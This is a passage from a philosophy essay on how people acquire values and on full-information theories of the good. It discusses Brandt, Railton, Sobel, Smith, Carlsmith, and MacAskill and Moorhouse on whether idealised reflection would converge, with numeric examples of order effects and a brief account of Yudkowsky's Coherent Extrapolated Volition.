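Callard thinks such changes happen gradually, and that we misdescribe them if we picture a single choice between two lives. The student learns to value music over years, correcting herself as she goes, so her later love of it is partly her own achievement. She wants to love music because of the value she thinks it has. The widower who joined a choir for his health also came to love music, but he was looking for something to care about, and beekeeping might have served him just as well.

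In terms of the earlier numbers, she might value a life with music at 3 now and expect to value it at 9 later, and she treats her 3 as a poor estimate of its worth. Gandhi does not think his −100 is a poor estimate of what murder is worth, so he has no reason to defer to the murderer's opinion. This is why an aspirant can give weight to her future self's judgement without giving equal weight to every future self that would be content.

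A follower of Hume will say that the student already wants to appreciate whatever is worth appreciating and believes that music is, so she isn't acquiring a new value. Callard can reply that this general want does not explain why she perseveres with music rather than wine or chess. But her belief about music might explain that, and she would probably stop if she came to think music wasn't worth appreciating. The Humean account fits the start of the class better than the end. By the end she may love music for its own sake, whatever she thinks about things worth appreciating in general, and that love would be a new terminal value.

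The more serious difficulty is that people can also work their way into bad values. A boy might dimly admire the toughness of a local gang. Violence sickens him, but he suspects that the older members see something in it that he can't. He practises, makes himself watch, and corrects his squeamishness. After three years he enjoys hurting people and says he now understands what he was looking for. He changed as slowly and deliberately as the music student did.

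Conversely, if a pill made the student love Beethoven overnight, she might feel that she had cheated, but she would hardly react as Gandhi does to his pill. So the way a person acquires a value can explain why it is her own achievement without explaining why it is a good value to have. To explain why the student gains something and the boy does not, we have to say that music is worth loving and cruelty isn't. Parfit would readily say so. Someone who thinks there are no reasons for or against ends can say only that he prefers one outcome to the other.

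Even if some values are worth acquiring, someone trying to acquire a new one needs evidence that she will be a better judge once she has it. The music student has some evidence, because she already hears more in a piece on the tenth hearing than on the first, and people whose judgement she trusts about other things love the music. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire cannot try a little of the life first and has only the word of vampires, who would be just as enthusiastic if the bite had left them unable to see what they had lost.

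## The fully informed adviser

A human cannot judge a vampire's life from experience, and a vampire may have lost the ability to judge a human's. It would help to ask someone who understood both. Mill proposed a test like this for pleasures. If people who are fully acquainted with two pleasures prefer one of them, leaving morality aside, that one is better. Later philosophers replaced Mill's judges with a better-informed version of the person herself. On a full-information theory, what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and made no mistakes in reasoning. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and John Harsanyi among the theory's many supporters.

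If such a theory works, it can supply much of what introspection misses. Ruth would learn why she wants the promotion, and the healthy man who says he would rather die than live on dialysis would know what an ordinary afternoon on dialysis is like. Most full-information theories are about what is good for a person, but we can also use them to ask what she would want for its own sake if she had no false beliefs.

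### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter, without praise or pressure from others. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. Loeb (1995), in *Full-information Theories of Individual Good*, quotes Brandt's summary: "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic."

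Suppose a dog bit a man when he was four, and he has disliked dogs ever since. He now repeatedly pictures how rarely dogs bite and how friendly most of them are. By Brandt's definition, his dislike is irrational if it would fade, but rational if it would last however often he did this, even though it came from a single bite. The man in Parfit's example would keep his indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, because he already knows everything relevant.

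In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what his fully informed self would want his actual self to want or pursue. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which he can't discover by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Lonnie-Plus need not be thirsty himself to want this.

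The two tests can give opposite results for the same person. Suppose Nadia wants to read a detective novel. If she first learnt every relevant fact, she would know who the murderer was, and her wish to read the book would probably disappear. By Brandt's test, the wish is therefore irrational. Railton's adviser also knows the ending and has no wish to read the book, but she wants Nadia, who doesn't know it, to enjoy finding out. Brandt could reply that Nadia really wants to read a book whose ending she doesn't know. That wish might survive the therapy, but it would no longer be a wish to read this book, because she would already know the ending.

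They can also disagree about the widower whose doctor told him to find something to care about. Perhaps he would not want to sing however fully he pictured the facts about choral singing. An adviser who wants him to stay healthy would still want him to want to sing. Her advice is good, but from it he learns which desire would be useful to acquire, not what he already values for its own sake. To learn that from her, he would have to ask which things she wants him to have even if they lead to nothing else.

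### Why consult an informed self

According to Loeb, full-information theories appeal to people because they seem to respect two powerful intuitions. One is that a person's good must be able to motivate her. The other is that she can be wrong about her good, and can judge it better when she knows more. Loeb argues that no single theory can satisfy both.

Giving the informed self more knowledge makes her a better judge, but her wants may then appeal less to the actual person. Nadia might hear that she would love silence and solitude after studying every fact for a hundred years, and feel that this describes a stranger's good. We could keep the two selves close by limiting the information, as Brandt did when he counted only what was available, roughly the science of the person's own day. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. A man in 1930 might have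 wanted to smoke even after hearing everything scientists then knew about it. On Brandt's account, his wish would have been rational, but the same wish would not be rational in a grandson with the same tastes and lungs.

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Similarly, if things are good because we want them, it is hard to see why we should correct anyone's wants before relying on them.

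Sobel replies that the aim is to correct a person's picture of her options. Someone comparing ice creams might clean her palate first and try the flavours in several orders, so that the taste of toothpaste, for example, doesn't affect her reactions. Which flavour is best for her may still depend only on how she reacts. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, longs for a marriage she cannot have. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig the test to get a particular answer would not choose an informed self whose wishes are so hard to predict.

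This is a good defence of correcting people's beliefs about what their options are like. It gives much less support to other changes that philosophers make to the informed self, such as making her more sympathetic or her desires more consistent, because those changes don't help her see her options more accurately.

### One judge for many lives

To say which life would be best for Nadia, an adviser has to know what each life would be like. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. A description may not be enough, because some experiences can't be understood without having them. The adviser would therefore have to live the lives herself, and Sobel considered two ways she might do it.

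She could live each life in turn and remember it, but her memories would change the later lives. If one of them were the life of an Amish woman who has never known anything outside her community, she could not experience it as that woman would while remembering ten years as a film director. Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. She would then remember judging each life while she was living it, but these judgements might conflict, and nothing she had learnt would give her a way to decide between them.

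Connie Rosati added in 1995 that different lives take different characters to appreciate. It is hard for one person to appreciate both a hermit's life and a politician's, because that would take loving both quiet and company. Someone who managed it would be so unlike Nadia that her advice would have no special authority for Nadia.

*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the essayist Gwern, collects several replies. Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 dissertation that a judge can assess a life accurately without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell suggested comparing lives two at a time and using points to settle ties and circular rankings. He accepted that the result would be rough, as it is when people rank flavours of ice cream. Gwern himself replies that Sobel requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, but an agent following any ethical theory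 can make mistakes.

One of Gwern's readers objected that some lives are easy to compare, since a day spent reading a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Another answered that anyone can see that a program consisting only of the command "halt" will stop, but nobody has a method that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Both readers are right, but about different claims. Sobel and Rosati make it hard to believe that an informed self could rank every life a person might lead. But a woman facing a colostomy needs to compare only two lives, and even without a perfect adviser she can get better advice by asking people who have lived with a colostomy.

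We could also do without a single judge. Krister Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that what counts is how a person feels about a life while leading it, not how she would have felt about it had she led another. Each life is then judged from the inside. But if she would approve of each life while leading it, we have to compare the strength of her approval in each, which is as hard as putting the human's and the vampire's utilities on one scale.

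### The same facts in a different order

Facts can change what someone wants without giving them a reason for the change, as when the letter left the bereaved man no longer wanting company. Allan Gibbard objected to Brandt that vividly imagining other people's insides might make him not want to eat with them, even though facts about digestion give him little reason to eat alone.

When facts change someone's wants like this, the order in which she learns them can matter. Suppose Irene is deciding whether to leave her savings to a malaria charity or to her nephew. She will choose the charity if her concern for distant children, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. It starts at 0.4. She then learns two facts.

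- The first is how one child died of malaria, hour by hour. This moves her concern halfway from wherever it is to 1.
- The second is that malaria kills more than a thousand children a day. The number numbs her, and her concern falls by half.

| Order | After the first fact she hears | After both | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child, then the number | 0.70 | 0.35 | nephew |
| The number, then the child | 0.20 | 0.60 | charity |

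Irene learns the same two facts in either order, and she makes no error of logic. Whatever her concern was at the start, it ends up 0.25 higher if she hears about the child last.

By contrast, the order in which someone learns evidence about a matter of fact should not affect their conclusion. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have an infection or not. One test result is three times as likely if he has it as if he doesn't, and the result of a separate test is half as likely if he has it than if he doesn't. The odds of infection go from 1 to 3 and then to 1.5 if the doctor reads the results in that order, and from 1 to 0.5 and then to 1.5 if she reads them in the other.

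Brandt's therapy requires repeated exposure, so we can make Irene go over both facts many times. Her original level of concern then no longer affects the result, but her concern never settles. It falls to about 1/3 each time she thinks of the number and rises to about 2/3 each time she thinks of the child. Whether she leaves her money to the charity depends on which fact she thought about last.

Irene could try to consider both at once, or average the results of the two orders. The average is 0.475, which favours her nephew, but averaging treats the two orders as equally good. Someone might reasonably object that numbness distorts her judgement, because more deaths are a reason to care more. That is probably right, but it is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and Brandt wanted a test that did not depend on such judgements. Sobel's rationale does not help either, since she understands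 malaria equally well in both cases.

David Velleman made a related objection to Brandt in 1988. People can represent the same fact in words, pictures or figures, and each may affect their desires differently. So even a rule that set the order in which people considered the facts would not determine what they ended up desiring.

### Whether informed people would agree

If informed people everywhere came to want the same things, their values would no longer differ by culture. Michael Smith went further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that a person has a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want it done in her circumstances, and that such people would in fact agree. Fully rational people, in his sense, have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and have made their desires as coherent and unified as possible. He pointed out that moral argument has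 produced wide agreement on questions that once divided people, such as slavery. He accepted that if fully rational people would not agree, no such reasons exist.

Smith can use his requirement of unity to criticize the desires of Parfit's man, which would be simpler without the exception for Tuesdays. But a Pebblesorter has only one end, so her desires are already more unified than any human's. Making them more coherent would not lead her to care about kindness. Unless being an agent fixes some ends by itself, as Korsgaard believes, Smith needs another reason to expect her to agree with us. Sobel argued in 1999 that Smith had not given a good reason to expect agreement even among humans.

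Irene's example suggests that whether humans would agree depends on how they respond to information, not on what they valued at first. Her friend Joel also starts at 0.4 and learns the same facts, but the child's story moves him only a tenth of the way to 1. If both of them go over the facts many times, Irene's concern ends up moving between 1/3 and 2/3, and Joel's between 1/11 and 2/11. Two people who both responded to the facts as Irene does would end up alike even if one had begun at 0 and the other at 1.

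People might respond alike because they see the same reasons, as Smith hoped, or because they have similar brains. If similar brains are the reason, informed people in Lamalera and Stockholm could come to agree while a Pebblesorter with the same information did not. The humans' values would then be parochial to their species rather than to a culture.

### Acting on the wishes that agree

Yudkowsky accepted that limit in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed a goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. The AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed and leave people to decide the rest. The proposal did not depend on Smith's claim that everyone would agree about everything, and Yudkowsky did not claim to speak for non-human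 minds.

Yudkowsky also described three ways such a prediction could go wrong. A person's informed wishes may be so distant from her present ones that she could not understand them. They may be muddled because she wants incompatible things. They may also be spread out, meaning that small differences in how she came to be informed would lead to different wishes. Irene's wishes are spread out, since half of the possible orders lead to the charity and half to her nephew. The proposal would therefore have nothing to act on in her case, which is sensible because the answer depends on chance.

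The designers would still have to decide how much agreement is enough, how far to take the prediction, and what it means to become "more the people we wished we were". A man who enjoys his co-worker's failures may wish that he did not. If his informed self no longer enjoys them, the designers have let that wish overrule another desire, which he may have held just as strongly.

### Choices the adviser cannot make

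The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had been inclined to think that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he explains why he came to doubt that this could settle the question. He imagines a fully informed version of himself, which would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light reflected between tiny machines. It says that the patterns are a little like happiness, though not conscious, and that it can't explain their appeal to anyone with a human brain. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and the being tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

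By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced the being. But he would also become an egoist if he read a persuasive enough novel, and he might come to value bliss above everything if he spent a year in an experience machine. He needs a way to tell which changes would improve his judgement and which would only replace his values, and he considers three.

1. One process might be best whatever anyone thinks of it. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but a fully informed person still has to settle conflicts between her ends. If facts about the world cannot tell her what to want now, more of them will not do so later.

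2. The best process might be the one a person now trusts. But she may trust several that lead to different results. She could also be wrong to trust the one she prefers, as she might suspect if it told her to give up something she loved.

3. The best process might be the one her idealised self would choose. But she has to know how to idealise that self before she can ask it. Nor is it enough that the process approves of itself, since someone whom a cult had brainwashed into loving paperclips might be very grateful to the cult.

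Carlsmith also tries adding checks, with ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years while another ten check every step. But he could always ask for a hundred copies, or for more copies to check the checkers, and a judge who always defers to a better judge never reaches a decision.

Carlsmith concludes that the actual person has to choose which of these possible selves to listen to. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it.

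A defender of the theory can tolerate some vagueness. Carlsmith himself says that hardly any version of him that he would take seriously would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, so these versions can agree that doing so would be a mistake even if they disagree about much else. That much agreement makes informed selves useful advisers, but a theory on which their wishes *make* something good also has to say which selves count when they disagree.

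Carlsmith's own view also has a difficulty. If nothing the person now values settles her choice between two informed selves, the choice seems arbitrary. He admits he has no full answer, but he thinks such a choice differs from picking between two identical cans of soup because the person is not indifferent.

### Evidence about convergence

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the most detailed recent argument against expecting agreement. They think it unlikely, though not impossible, that people who could reflect with the help of advanced artificial intelligence would converge on the right values and act on them.

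They first question how much present agreement shows. Nearly everyone values health, but often as a means to something else. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences can both support a new hospital. Once everyone is healthy, the first may want to put people into constant bliss, while the second may think this would leave them with hardly any preferences to satisfy. People also have reasons to conform to their neighbours' values. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

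MacAskill and Moorhouse add that most people have done very little reflecting. Two people who leave the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection is like a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction, two people end up on average √2 times as far from each other as from where they began. Both average distances double when people reflect for four times as long.

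The comparison assumes that nothing makes people's values converge. Two people who respond to the facts as Irene does will get closer with each round, however far apart they begin. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that shared human preferences could make people converge precisely enough. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would be very unlikely to independently pick the same experiences, out of countless possible ones, as the most valuable. They think convergence would require some feature of the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and this would move other intelligent species in the same direction. They therefore find it less plausible than many people assume that humans would all agree with one another but not with aliens.

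MacAskill and Moorhouse argue convincingly that people would not agree on the best possible future, which is the claim they need. Their argument is weaker against partial agreement, since people might respond similarly enough to agree that torture is bad without ever agreeing on which pleasure is best. Some of their readers also expected that, on reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, which would make disagreement matter less. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a person's reflective self may care as little about other people's reflective selves as adults do about the classmates they had at six.

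Professional philosophers have thought about values more than most people, and they still disagree. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third favoured each of the three main families of ethical theory, which focus on results, duties and character. They agreed much more about the experience machine, which about three-quarters said they would not enter. But many of them learnt the case from the same books, and may have learnt the expected answer too.

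Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. So even trained reasoners can reach different conclusions from the same material, as Irene does, though reading a few dilemmas is very different from years of reflection.

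A better experiment would start with people who disagree, such as Australian and Pakistani parents who disagree about obedience. Researchers would give them the same facts about children's safety and later success, in random order, let them discuss these for several months, and then ask each parent in private whether they wanted obedience for its own sake. If the answers grew closer and the order made no difference, that would be evidence that informed people tend toward the same values. If parents who had heard the facts in different orders still disagreed, we should doubt that they had a single set of informed wishes to discover. If only their public answers grew closer, they were probably conforming.

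Even if the parents agreed, we would not know whether they had recognised the same reasons or merely responded alike because they had the same kind of brain. To find out, researchers would need to present the same facts and arguments to intelligent beings with a different evolutionary history.
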